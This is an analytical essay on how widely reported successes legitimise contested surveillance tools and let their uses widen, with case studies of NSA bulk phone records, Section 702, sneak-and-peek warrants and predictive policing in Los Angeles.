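# How high-profile successes win acceptance for contested surveillance and AI tools, and how their uses then widen

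## Function creep, legitimation and what one success proves

Police forces, intelligence agencies and armies keep acquiring tools that raise objections about rights, accuracy or safety, including face recognition, bulk collection of phone records, DNA databases, crime-forecasting software and, more recently, large AI models. Some of these tools win acceptance after one widely reported success, often during a manhunt, a riot or a war, and officials then use them for purposes that nobody approved at the start. Scholars call this growth in uses function creep. Legitimation is the process by which a disputed practice comes to seem acceptable or normal. Whether legitimation causes function creep, and whether that is wrong when the tool works, depends a good deal on what a single success can prove.

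### What counts as function creep

Hundreds of publications a year criticize function creep, but *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) was the first paper about the concept itself. It defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

A system's "proper activity" is what it is supposed to do, so somebody must have set its purpose beforehand. "Transformative" means the change must be more than growth. A list of stolen cars that doubles in length is still a list of stolen cars, but it becomes something else if the police start adding the movements of every driver. "Imperceptibly" means the change happens in steps so small or so quiet that nobody treats them as a decision. Koops notes that "creep" carries overtones of slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness. "Therewith contestable"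 means that people have grounds to dispute the change because it altered the system's nature without anyone admitting it, though the change isn't necessarily wrong. Function creep is therefore a gradual widening of a system's uses that changes what kind of system it is and that nobody openly decided on.

Like function creep, innovation changes things in kind. For Koops, the difference is that in function creep people have not sufficiently acknowledged the change as one that needs discussion. The same new use can therefore be function creep in one country and ordinary lawmaking in another whose parliament debated it and voted. Many writers use the term more loosely. *Criminal Data Function Creep* (Lageson, 2026), a study of automated background checks, uses it to mean simply the unintended use of data for another purpose.

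Mission creep, the expansion of a project beyond its original goals, is distinct from function creep, and an organisation can do it without changing its technology. As an example, a 2015 opinion piece on Common Dreams described three "success stories" that the US Department of Homeland Security advertised for 2014 from its fusion centers, which are offices that pool intelligence. None of the three involved terrorism.

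The term "surveillance creep" is older and narrower than "function creep". Gary Marx used it in *Now the Techno-Snoopers Want to Get Into Our Genes* (1989) for invasive technology that is introduced for limited purposes and then silently spreads beyond them. His examples included drug tests, which were once only for workers in nuclear plants but by 1989 were required of bank tellers and some junior high students. Marx suggested that this happens because each extra use of an existing system costs less than the first, past intrusions become precedents, and interest groups lobby for more.

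Control creep, the subject of Innes's *Control Creep* (2001), is by far the broadest of the three. It is the spread into more of daily life of all the means by which a society responds to deviance, including laws, private guards and the design of housing estates.

Kornweitz objects to the term "function creep" in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, Kornweitz argues, so calling repurposing "creep" presents the normal case as an accident and implies that someone had the system under control. The problem does not always involve a technical change. When the UN's World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data-analysis firm Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies.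 The programme said Palantir had no access to personal data, but the mere possibility of a new use put people at risk.

Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, had already quoted the media scholar Mark Andrejevic's point that the methods for spotting credit risk, or customers about to change phone company, are also used to look for terrorists. The objection is stronger for general-purpose AI models, which have no obvious proper activity to depart from. EU lawmakers, in a passage quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), define such a model partly as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

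Kornweitz is right about the technology, and new uses should not come as a surprise. But a system's ability to do something doesn't determine who may use it for that. For a general-purpose system, the baseline has to be the purpose that a legislature, a contract or an agency's stated policy gave it. If there is no such purpose, that is worth recording too.

### How a disputed practice becomes acceptable

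Most later researchers of organisations follow Mark Suchman's definition of legitimacy, according to Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016) in *Organizational Legitimacy*. Under it, an entity is legitimate when people generally perceive or assume that its actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by their society's norms, values and beliefs. In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) divided legitimacy into three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its judgement that the conduct is right, and cognitive legitimacy on the practice being so familiar that people take it for granted.

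When a camera network helps to find a murderer, it gains pragmatic legitimacy because residents feel safer, and moral legitimacy because many think it good in itself that murderers go to prison. If nobody remembers the street without cameras ten years later, the network has cognitive legitimacy. This form is closest to function creep because it involves no judgement. Deephouse and colleagues similarly distinguish a "proper" organisation, which somebody has recently examined and approved, from an "accepted" one, which nobody has examined lately. They regard the accepted organisation as more secure.

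They also draw on earlier work to distinguish performance challenges from value challenges. In a performance challenge, critics say that an organisation fails to deliver, while in a value challenge they say that it should not be doing this at all, however well it does it. A success answers only the first kind. A correct match answers the claim that face recognition does not work, but it does not answer the objection that the state should not be able to name everyone at a demonstration, and may even add to that worry.

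### The sequence, and two causes inside it

Put together, the pattern has six steps.

1. An agency has, or could easily get, a tool whose use people dispute.
2. A crisis comes: an attack, riot, manhunt, epidemic or war that holds wide public attention.
3. The agency uses the tool in that crisis, and the public learns of it.
4. Officials, vendors or journalists credit the tool with a success.
5. Opposition weakens, and other agencies take up the tool.
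6. A legislature, a court or the agency itself extends the authority to use it, for purposes unconnected with the crisis.

This order is idealised, and real events skip or reorder steps. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) reconstructs a small Danish case in which the later steps happened with hardly any crisis. Denmark opened its police DNA database in 2000 for homicide, sexual assault, arson and a few other serious crimes. Burglary had never come up in six years of political debate, and the law did not let police register burglars, but it did let them store unidentified traces from any crime scene. Police on the island of Bornholm, who had what they called an epidemic of burglaries, began collecting cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles. In early 2001 one man's profile matched four stored traces, and prosecutors eventually charged him with 44 counts of burglary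 and theft. Most other districts copied the method. By 2004 the unidentified profiles from burglaries outnumbered everything else in the database combined. In 2005, after about four years of this practice, parliament changed the law to let police register burglars and most others charged with imprisonable offences.

Bornholm is a fairly pure case of one cause of widening, the proof that a success seems to give. The other cause is the demand that a crisis creates, which can arise without any success. Innes submitted his essay six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when British and American politicians were already proposing new powers while tacitly recognising that these could probably give only limited protection. He called the attacks a "signal crime", a rare and shocking event that the media present as a sign of a public problem that must be addressed. He wrote that "failure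 legitimates expansion", meaning that agencies struggling with the new problem can then ask for more money and powers.

The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), explained why governments often respond to a crisis with a measure that already existed. Problems, proposals and political moods develop separately, and occasionally an event brings them together and opens a "policy window". Before the window closes, advocates push through proposals they have had ready for years. On this account, a crisis can make a tool more likely to be adopted even though the evidence for it is the same.

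Timing helps to distinguish the effect of a crisis from the effect of a success. If lawmakers extend a power before anyone knows what the tool did, the crisis is the cause. If they extend it in a quiet year and its supporters cite a result, the result probably mattered. Often both causes are present, and officials who want a power out of fear or ambition will cite a success if they have one.

Research on public opinion supports the part of the argument about fear, with complications. Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed 1,448 Americans between November 2001 and January 2002. People who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, but those who distrusted the government were reluctant to give up civil liberties for security however threatened they felt. The survey shows only an association. In the same months, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues ran an experiment on 973 Americans, using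 news material to make some fearful and others angry about terrorism. Fear raised people's estimates of the risk, and anger lowered them. Anger also increased support for deporting foreigners without valid visas, while fear increased support for closer ties with Muslim countries. So reminding people of an attack does not push them all towards harsher measures. The researchers did not tell respondents in either study that a tool had caught a terrorist, so neither study measured the effect of a claimed success.

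There is a psychological reason to expect one, though. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. Most people wrongly think that K is more often the first letter of an English word than the third, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. Famous arrests can likewise make successes seem more common than they are, since they come to mind easily and searches that return nothing rarely become news.

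### Do emergency powers come back down?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew in each great emergency of the twentieth century and shrank afterwards, but never to the size it would have been without the emergency. This ratchet effect occurred because new agencies and their clients survived and people had grown used to a larger state.

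Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors who defend broad executive discretion in emergencies, argued against the idea in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They questioned what mechanism would stop institutions that expand their powers when a threat appears from reducing them when it passes. They also did not see American history as a steady loss of liberty from one emergency to the next.

Marx's causes partly explain how function creep happens. A database is cheap to extend once someone has paid for it, and the people whose jobs depend on it will argue for it every year, while its opponents have other priorities. But Marx also gave evidence that surveillance does not always expand. After Watergate and the exposure of COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert operations against domestic political groups, officials changed the rules, and domestic national-security investigations fell from thousands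 to fewer than 50 a year. He thought such restraint exceptional. In Denmark, Bøge and Lauritsen found function creep that had stalled. EU governments meant to link their national DNA databases by August 2011, but five years later incompatible software and profiles still kept the Danish one partly outside.

Sweden at first refused to widen a preventive surveillance power, but later did so. Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) summarises his study of the law's preparatory documents back to 1945. A 1970s act allowed preventive phone-tapping of suspected foreign terrorists whom Sweden could not deport, usually three people a year at most. After an assassin killed Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a committee considered extending the act to citizens and refused, calling further exceptions out of the question. Sweden dropped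 that limit in 2007, after the attacks in New York, Madrid and London, and the government then cited the old act to argue that its new powers were nothing unusual.

A strict ratchet, in which emergency powers never shrink, cannot explain the 1980s, and the 2007 argument from precedent is exactly what Marx described. It is reasonable to conclude that these powers can be cut back but that this does not happen by itself. Finding out how often it happens requires counting cases.

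### Four things a success might show

Suppose a disputed tool helps to catch somebody. People draw at least four conclusions from this, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

- The tool can work. One case is enough for this, provided the account of it is accurate.
- The tool works often. This takes a count of all the uses, including those that produced nothing.
- The tool has a net contribution, meaning something beyond what investigators would have achieved without it. This takes a comparison.
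- The tool will work elsewhere, on other crimes, places or people. This takes evidence from there.

A hypothetical example shows how much one publicised success can differ from a tool's overall record. A police force uses a new search tool in 1,000 investigations and gets a useful lead in 20. Detectives would have solved 12 of those 20 cases just as fast without it. The tool also leads officers to stop 5 wrong people. One of the 20 cases makes national news.

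The news story shows that the tool can work. It produced leads in 20 of 1,000 investigations, or 2 per cent. Excluding the 12 in which the lead made no difference leaves 8 cases, or 0.8 per cent. There were also 5 wrong stops, which is one for every four leads, or five for every eight cases in which the tool made a difference. If each search takes an analyst two hours, the force has used 2,000 hours, or 250 for each case the tool helped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the analysts could have done with the time, which Marx, in *Techno-Fallacies of the Information Age*, includes among the things enthusiasts forget to count.

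Eight is also a small number. If the true average is eight per thousand, another thousand investigations of the same kind would usually produce between three and fourteen.

If a case were picked at random from the 20, there would be a 60 per cent chance (12 in 20) that the tool made no difference to it. The chance tends to be higher for the famous case that persuades the public, because journalists cover shocking crimes. These get a hundred detectives, a hotline and a reward, so somebody would probably have solved them anyway. There could be exceptions, such as a murder that has gone unsolved for decades.

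Finally, suppose the force extends the tool to 100,000 minor offences, where the photographs are worse and nobody double-checks a match. The rate of wrong stops stays at 5 in 1,000, but the net contribution halves to 4 in 1,000. The tool now makes a difference in 400 cases and leads officers to stop 500 wrong people. The software is the same, but it now harms more often than it helps, unlike in the original cases.

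### The case for calling it learning

Perhaps "function creep" is too suspicious a name for this. People try a new tool cautiously on the worst crimes, find that it works, and extend it, as they do with medicines. The first limits may have reflected ignorance rather than principle, and keeping them once people know more also harms people. Danish burglary victims presumably did not mind what happened on Bornholm. Bøge and Lauritsen themselves say that surveillance creep is not necessarily negative, and the Danish parliament did vote in the end.

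This reading will be right about some cases, and it can be tested. People who are learning look at failures as well as successes, so there should be a count of all uses, preferably by someone who does not sell or operate the tool, before the authority to use it widens. They also test the tool for each new purpose, so they would try it on burglaries before assuming that it works for them as it did for murders.

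The most telling sign of learning is that bad results lead to narrower use, or at least a pause, just as good results lead to wider use. If use expands after a success because the tool works, and after a failure because it needs more data or fewer restrictions, the results have no effect on the decision. Swedish law provides an example. The 2007 act required particular reasons to assume that a specific person would commit a serious crime. Evaluators found this hard to satisfy in practice, and in 2015 legislators lowered the threshold. Naarttijärvi uses the term "safeguard rollbacks" for such changes, which weaken the protections around a power but leave its purpose the same. The threshold may have been too high, but a low yield can also mean that there was little to find. Telling the two apart requires evidence that the safeguard was blocking useful surveillance.

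Learning can also answer only objections about how well a tool works. The number of burglaries solved cannot show whether a state ought to keep the DNA of people it has charged but not convicted. That question is about values and should be decided openly, even when the tool works perfectly.

For any particular tool, then, what did people dispute before the crisis, its performance or its legitimacy as such? What did it contribute to the famous success beyond ordinary detective work or other methods? Did its uses, its users or the people it targeted expand afterwards, or did its safeguards change? Did a crisis or a result drive the change, and did anyone openly decide on it? What, if anything, stopped or slowed the expansion?

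## American surveillance programmes after 11 September 2001

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, to collect data inside the country without court orders. Part of the programme collected telephone records in bulk, mostly of calls within the United States. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that the NSA had such a database, but the government did not confirm it until a leak in 2013. Until then the programme had needed the acceptance only of officials, some members of Congress and the judges of a secret court, and the public claims of its success were made after the leak to defend it.

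### From presidential order to court order

Bush at first justified the programme by the terrorist threat, renewing it every 30 to 45 days with a new assessment of that threat. Officials involved nicknamed these assessments "scary memos", according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a review by five inspectors general. In 2004 Justice Department lawyers disputed the legality of part of the programme, and senior officials there and at the FBI considered resigning. The White House made changes and began moving the collection under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress had created in 1978 to rule in secret on wiretaps of individual targets.

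The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved bulk collection of internet records in 2004. In May 2006 it approved bulk collection of telephone records, on an application that relied heavily on its 2004 opinion. The legal basis for the telephone programme was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks. Section 215 let the FBI ask the court for business records relevant to an investigation. The new orders required certain telephone companies to send the NSA nearly all their call records every day for 90 days, after which the government applied again.

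The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, studied the programme with access to classified files. In its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), three of the five members concluded that it bore "almost no resemblance" to what the statute described. They found that the records had no link to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and that calling them all "relevant" made the word meaningless. They also objected that the companies had to hand over records that did not yet exist, and that the statute gave records to the FBI, not the NSA. No judge wrote an opinion explaining the legal reasoning for the phone programme until August 2013, seven years after the first order. In the meantime, Congress twice postponed the expiry of Section 215 without changing its text, when the government had never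 said publicly that it read the text as allowing such a programme.

The database's use hardly widened, since the court's orders allowed searches only for terrorism. But the law changed in kind, from a power to fetch particular records to a power to collect everyone's, with each step building on the previous one as a precedent. This fits Koops's definition of function creep better than a simple change of purpose would.

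### How a query spread

An NSA analyst began each search with one telephone number, the "seed". Before the search, one of 22 designated officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist organisation. If an American used the number, the suspicion could not rest solely on activity protected by the First Amendment, such as attending a rally or a particular place of worship, though that activity could count as part of the case.

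The software then returned every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop) and every number in contact with those in turn (the third hop). PCLOB illustrated the growth by supposing that each number has 75 new contacts:

- First hop: 75 numbers.
- Second hop: 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers.
- Third hop: 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers.

The NSA queried fewer than 300 seed numbers in 2012. At about 420,000 numbers each, those queries could bring in the records of more than 120 million telephones, although the true figure would be lower because people share contacts. The strict suspicion rule applied to the initial queries, but the results went into a separate store that analysts could search without showing suspicion again.

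For almost three years the NSA compared incoming records each day with an "alert list" that included numbers that had not met the required standard of suspicion. In January 2009 only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met it. Judge Reggie Walton of the surveillance court wrote that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no significant intentional misuse and blamed such failures on the system's complexity and scale. In January 2014 President Barack Obama limited searches to two hops from a seed number instead of three and required a court to approve each seed.

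### Testing the 54 plots

The *Guardian* published the first documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, on 5 June 2013. Within weeks the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, said that its programmes had helped to understand or disrupt 54 terrorist activities around the world. The White House and members of Congress repeated the figure, often as 54 attacks prevented, and Queally (2014) reported it that way.

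Alexander's own breakdown of the 54 cases listed 42 plots and 12 cases of support for terrorists, such as sending money. Only 13 of the 54 had any link to the United States. The total covered both the phone records programme and a second programme, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which collects the contents of foreigners' messages from American companies. The phone records could have mattered only in the 13 American cases, and Alexander said they had contributed something in 12. When senators asked how often they had been decisive, the NSA's deputy director, John Inglis, could point to one case.

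PCLOB reviewed the classified evidence and did not find "a single instance" of a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The records had supplied extra leads about suspects whom investigators already knew, but the FBI was mostly gathering the same information itself. They had also helped to show that some foreign plots had no American connection, but the board called the records' overall value "minimal".

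In the 2009 review, the Justice Department's inspector general had already concluded that information from the wider presidential programme generally played a limited role in the FBI's counter-terrorism work. Four years later, officials publicly credited successor programmes with a far greater contribution, and the public had no way to check the claim.

*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, by Cahall, Bergen, Schneider and Sterman for the think tank New America, examined what had started the investigations of 225 people charged in the United States with terrorism since the attacks. Most began with informants, tips from communities or targeted intelligence work. According to SC Magazine's *NSA surveillance programs have done little to stop terrorism*, phone metadata played a notable role in 1.8 per cent of the cases (about 4 people), and NSA programmes of all kinds prompted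 7.5 per cent (about 17 people).

A commentator on the national security law site Lawfare called New America's study "fatally flawed". Its sample does exclude people arrested by foreign governments and people the authorities stopped without a charge, and public court files may not mention an NSA tip. These gaps matter a good deal for Section 702, which targets people abroad, but less for the collection of American phone records, which was meant to find suspects in the United States. PCLOB reached a similar conclusion about the phone records from secret files that New America never saw.

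Inglis had one case in mind, that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver. The FBI had investigated Moalin in 2003 and closed the file. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that a San Diego number had been in indirect contact with a number linked to al-Shabaab, the Somali militant group. The FBI reopened the case and tapped Moalin's phone, and in 2013 a jury convicted him and three others of sending or conspiring to send $10,900 to the group. Moalin was sentenced to 18 years in prison. Nobody in the case had planned an attack, and PCLOB thought the FBI might have found Moalin without the NSA.

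In September 2020 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that the bulk collection had violated FISA and might well have violated the Constitution. It nevertheless upheld the convictions, because the judges had read the classified record and were confident that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. To the extent that officials' public statements had created a contrary impression, the court wrote, that impression was "inconsistent with the contents of the classified record". The only success that officials could attribute to the programme was therefore a small financing case, and they had overstated the programme's part in it.

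### Is a plot the right unit?

Defenders of the programme think that counting plots misses most of what intelligence is for. In October 2013 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, proposed a "peace of mind" measure. He said that after the Boston Marathon bombing that April, analysts had used these tools to check whether there was a second plot against New York. There was not, and knowing that quickly helps a city decide whether to shut its subway. Two PCLOB members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, wrote separately to disagree with the majority's recommendation to end the programme, partly on similar grounds. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, in effect compared the programme to insurance, saying it would need to succeed only once to be invaluable.

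The agencies also argue that even empty searches are useful. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), an empty result can clear a person who merely shares a name and travel pattern with a terrorist, sparing them an investigation. Section 702 is usually judged by its share of finished intelligence. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026), and an official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, credits it with 77 per cent of the FBI's technical reporting on Russia and the same share on Iran.

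Defenders of the programme are right that the number of plots stopped is too narrow a measure of its value, since most intelligence work consists of ruling things out. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board accepted that the phone records helped investigators avoid false leads, but asked whether that justified collecting records of every American's calls. The argument that the programme is worth keeping as insurance is harder to accept, because no run of failures could count against it. Morell also argued that the programme would probably have prevented the 2001 attacks, since one hijacker had telephoned a known al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego. Cahall and colleagues pointed out, however, that the authorities already knew two of the hijackers were in the United States, and that the agencies had failed to share the information.

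The case for Section 702 is much stronger. In a separate report in July 2014, PCLOB found that it had helped to discover previously unknown plotters and played a key role in disrupting specific plots. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on it, though that share does not show how much the agencies could have learned by other means. The claim of 54 cases covered both programmes, so Section 702's record made the weaker programme look more effective.

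### What the public made of it

The successes claimed for the NSA's surveillance in the summer of 2013 did not stop public acceptance from falling. In July 2013, 50 per cent of Americans polled by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, approved of the government's collection of telephone and internet data for anti-terrorism purposes and 44 per cent disapproved. By January 2014, 40 per cent approved and 53 per cent disapproved. The leaks continued throughout those months, so the polls cannot isolate the effect of the claims.

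In Pew's longer series, public opinion follows the sense of threat more closely than any news about whether surveillance works. Just after the 2001 attacks, 55 per cent thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, and 35 per cent did not. Ten years later, 40 per cent thought so and 54 per cent did not. Pew also asked whether people worried more that anti-terrorism policies went too far in restricting liberties or did not go far enough to protect the country. In 2004, "not far enough" led by 49 to 29. In July 2013, "too far" led for the first time, by 47 to 35. In September 2014, after the armed group Islamic State had overrun much of Iraq and released videos of beheadings, "not far enough" led again by 50 to 35, although nobody had produced better evidence for bulk collection in between.

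### Reform in 2015, lapse in 2020

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. On 2 June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended it. Phone companies would keep their own records, and once the surveillance court had approved a particular number, the NSA could obtain the call records of that number and of the numbers in contact with it. The leak had made these changes possible. Before it, customers could not show an ordinary court that the NSA held their records. The phone companies could challenge their orders before the surveillance court, but by August 2013 none had done so.

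Under the narrower system, the NSA still received more than 530 million call records in 2017 from orders covering 40 targets. In 2018 it found that some companies had sent records it had no authority to receive, and it deleted everything the system had collected since 2015. It stopped using the system early in 2019.

PCLOB's *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program* (2020) put the programme's cost at about $100 million over four years. The NSA issued 15 intelligence reports from the programme, but only two contained information the FBI did not already have, and one of those led to an investigation. PCLOB attributed this partly to terrorists' move to chat applications and encrypted messages, which call records do not capture. Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal, and the law returned to its narrower pre-2001 wording,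 with an exception for investigations already under way.

This is the clearest case of a post-2001 surveillance power being cut back, and it counts against the claim that such powers only ever grow. The reversal took 19 years, a leak, court rulings, two reports by an oversight board and a technology that was going out of date. Orders for business records continue. ODNI counted 268,369 unique identifiers, such as phone numbers, in the information these orders produced in 2025, up from 63,260 the year before.

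### The programme Congress stopped early

Another data project ended much sooner. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up Total Information Awareness under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. Researchers were to find ways of searching many databases together, potentially including travel, credit-card and medical records, for patterns that might precede an attack. Unlike the NSA's contact chains, which started with a suspect, this project would have searched everybody's transactions to find suspects.

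DARPA announced its Total Information Awareness project publicly, with a logo of an all-seeing eye casting a beam over the globe. Newspapers attacked the project in November 2002, and Congress restricted its use on Americans the following February. DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness. In July 2003 senators exposed a related plan for an online market in which traders would bet on events such as assassinations, and John Poindexter, who ran the project, resigned. Congress removed the funding that September. The project had run experiments but had led to no arrests, so its defenders had no success to cite.

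Parts of the programme survived. The same legislation let DARPA continue work on speech recognition, translation and war games, and a classified annex allowed other agencies to use some of the tools for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two main components had moved to a research office at NSA headquarters. The core prototype became "Basketball", and Genoa II, a set of tools to help analysts anticipate attacks, became "Topsail".

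The phone records programme ran at the same time as Total Information Awareness, took in data on far more people than DARPA's experiments did, and had no better results. Congress could debate Total Information Awareness and cut its funding, but most members did not know about the phone records programme. This suggests that Total Information Awareness was cut because it was public, rather than because it lacked a success, and that secrecy protected the phone records programme as well-known successes have protected others.

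### Secret searches and the war on drugs

Police normally have to tell people that they have searched their home or office. Section 213 of the Patriot Act let judges delay that notice if giving it might, for instance, endanger someone or lead to the destruction of evidence. Critics called warrants with delayed notice "sneak and peek" warrants. The Justice Department defended the provision as a vital tool against terrorism, and reported using it 47 times in roughly the law's first year and a half.

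The federal courts' administrative office later had to publish annual counts of requests, including requests to extend a delay. Its figures for selected fiscal years are below.

| Fiscal year | Requests | Drug cases | Terrorism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 763 | about 65% | 3 |
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 (76%) | 37 (0.9%) |
| 2011 | 6,775 | 5,093 (75%) | 31 (0.5%) |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 (84%) | 51 (0.5%) |

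There were 58 terrorism cases in 2012. Total requests grew almost fifteenfold over five years, though more complete reporting may explain some of the early growth. Terrorism cases never reached 1 per cent of the total in that time.

Senator Russ Feingold raised the 2008 figures with David Kris, an assistant attorney general, at a hearing in 2009. Kris answered that the power was for criminal cases, so "it's not surprising to me that it applies in drug cases". His reading of the law was correct. Section 213 covered any federal crime, and some appeals courts had allowed delayed notice in drug investigations before 2001. The searches were therefore within the law, but almost all of them fell outside the reason the public had been given for it. Section 213 is a good example of Kingdon's policy window, in which a crisis allows officials to pass a measure they already wanted. Unlike Section 215,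 it had no expiry date, so nobody had to defend the drug searches to keep it.

### Searching for Americans in foreign intelligence

Section 702, which Congress enacted in 2008, lets agencies collect, without individual warrants, the messages of foreigners abroad who use American services. This includes messages that Americans send to these targets. FBI staff can search the bureau's share of the collection using an American's name, phone number or email address. Each search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, though until 2024 it could instead be reasonably likely to find evidence of a crime.

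In May 2023 the government released a 2022 surveillance court opinion that described how FBI staff had broken this rule in more than 278,000 searches. They searched for 133 people arrested during the protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that a foreign power was trying to influence it, but only eight of the search terms had a sufficient foreign connection. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, another ran more than 23,000 searches on presumed Americans to look for foreign influence, with no indication that there was any. Nobody opened the underlying messages as a result of those searches. The FBI replied that the errors happened before it tightened its rules in 2021 and 2022.

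These searches broke the rules, so they were misuse rather than a formal widening of the system's purpose. But they show how a foreign intelligence collection comes to be used for domestic political matters when there is a crisis at home and searching is easy.

After the FBI changed its systems and Congress wrote stricter rules into law, the number of search terms for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. It rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 law also banned most searches that seek only evidence of crime. Its main exception is for material that prosecutors must disclose to defendants, and the FBI ran 1,081 such searches in 2025. ODNI also reported that from 2023 to 2025 the FBI opened no ordinary criminal investigations of Americans based on Section 702 data. By this measure, the worst fear about Section 702,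 that a spying tool would become an everyday police tool, has not come true.

The estimated number of foreign targets also grew over the same years, from about 89,000 in 2013 to 268,590 in 2023 and 349,823 in 2025. The 2024 law that restricted searches also extended the definition of foreign intelligence to international drug trafficking. In February 2025 the court refused the first application under the new definition because the privacy rules of the NSA and CIA did not explicitly include a stricter test for information about Americans. It approved an amended application in April. Drugs were again the next use after terrorism, but this time Congress voted on the change openly, so on Koops's account it was lawmaking and not function creep.

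### The renewal that failed

Congress had always given Section 702 an expiry date, and in 2024 set it at 20 April 2026. As that date approached, members of both parties held out for a rule requiring the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages. After an overnight standoff, Congress postponed the expiry by ten days, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supports the warrant rule. Congress later postponed it again, to 12 June.

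Supporters cited Section 702's successes, but these did not secure its renewal. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quoted President Donald Trump crediting the power with helping the military "both in Venezuela and Iran". *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash* (2026) reports that Democrats would not support an extension while Bill Pulte was in line to become acting Director of National Intelligence, and that Trump demanded that any extension be tied to an election bill. The House failed to pass an extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008. The warrant dispute had kept the renewals short, but the disputes over Pulte's appointment and the unrelated election bill did at least as much to end them.

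Collection continued regardless. In March the surveillance court had approved the government's procedures for a year, and the law's transition rules keep that approval in force until it expires. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), companies still have to comply and the court can still compel them. That may be why lawmakers were in no hurry a month later, when Roll Call published *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Two senior Republican senators had also asked the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap.

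In November the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law, warning of a risk to lives at home and to troops abroad. Some members want to attach it to the annual defence bill. EFF and more than 25 other groups oppose that because it would avoid a separate debate and vote. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, reported no settlement of either the defence bill question or the warrant dispute. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that the court's approval runs out on 17 March 2027. After that, without a new law, the government will generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each foreigner whose messages it wants to collect through American companies.

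## Predictive policing in Los Angeles and Chicago

In the 2010s dozens of American police departments adopted crime-forecasting software. Vendors and police chiefs had no famous arrest to point to, so they relied on published percentages for how much more accurate the software was than a human analyst and how much it reduced crime. Percentages should be better evidence than a single success because they include failures.

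Predictive policing software came in two kinds, place-based and person-based. Place-based forecasting divides a city into small squares and ranks them by the chance of a crime there during the next shift. The best-known product was PredPol, which the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) first used in 2011. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a person-based system that the city's police began in 2012, scored people by their risk of shooting someone or being shot. Critics doubted that either kind worked. They also objected that the software learned from police records, which partly reflect where officers have looked for crime, and that a score singles people out for something they have not done.

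### The Los Angeles trials

PredPol's founders adapted their mathematics from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely. The expected rate of crime in a square at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-run rate, estimated from the past year's crime reports. Each earlier crime in the square, at time tᵢ, adds an amount that shrinks over time. Each crime sets off θ more on average, and ω is how fast the effect wears off. If a square has a long-run rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, a burglary there doubles the rate to 0.04. After a week the rate has dropped to about 0.03.

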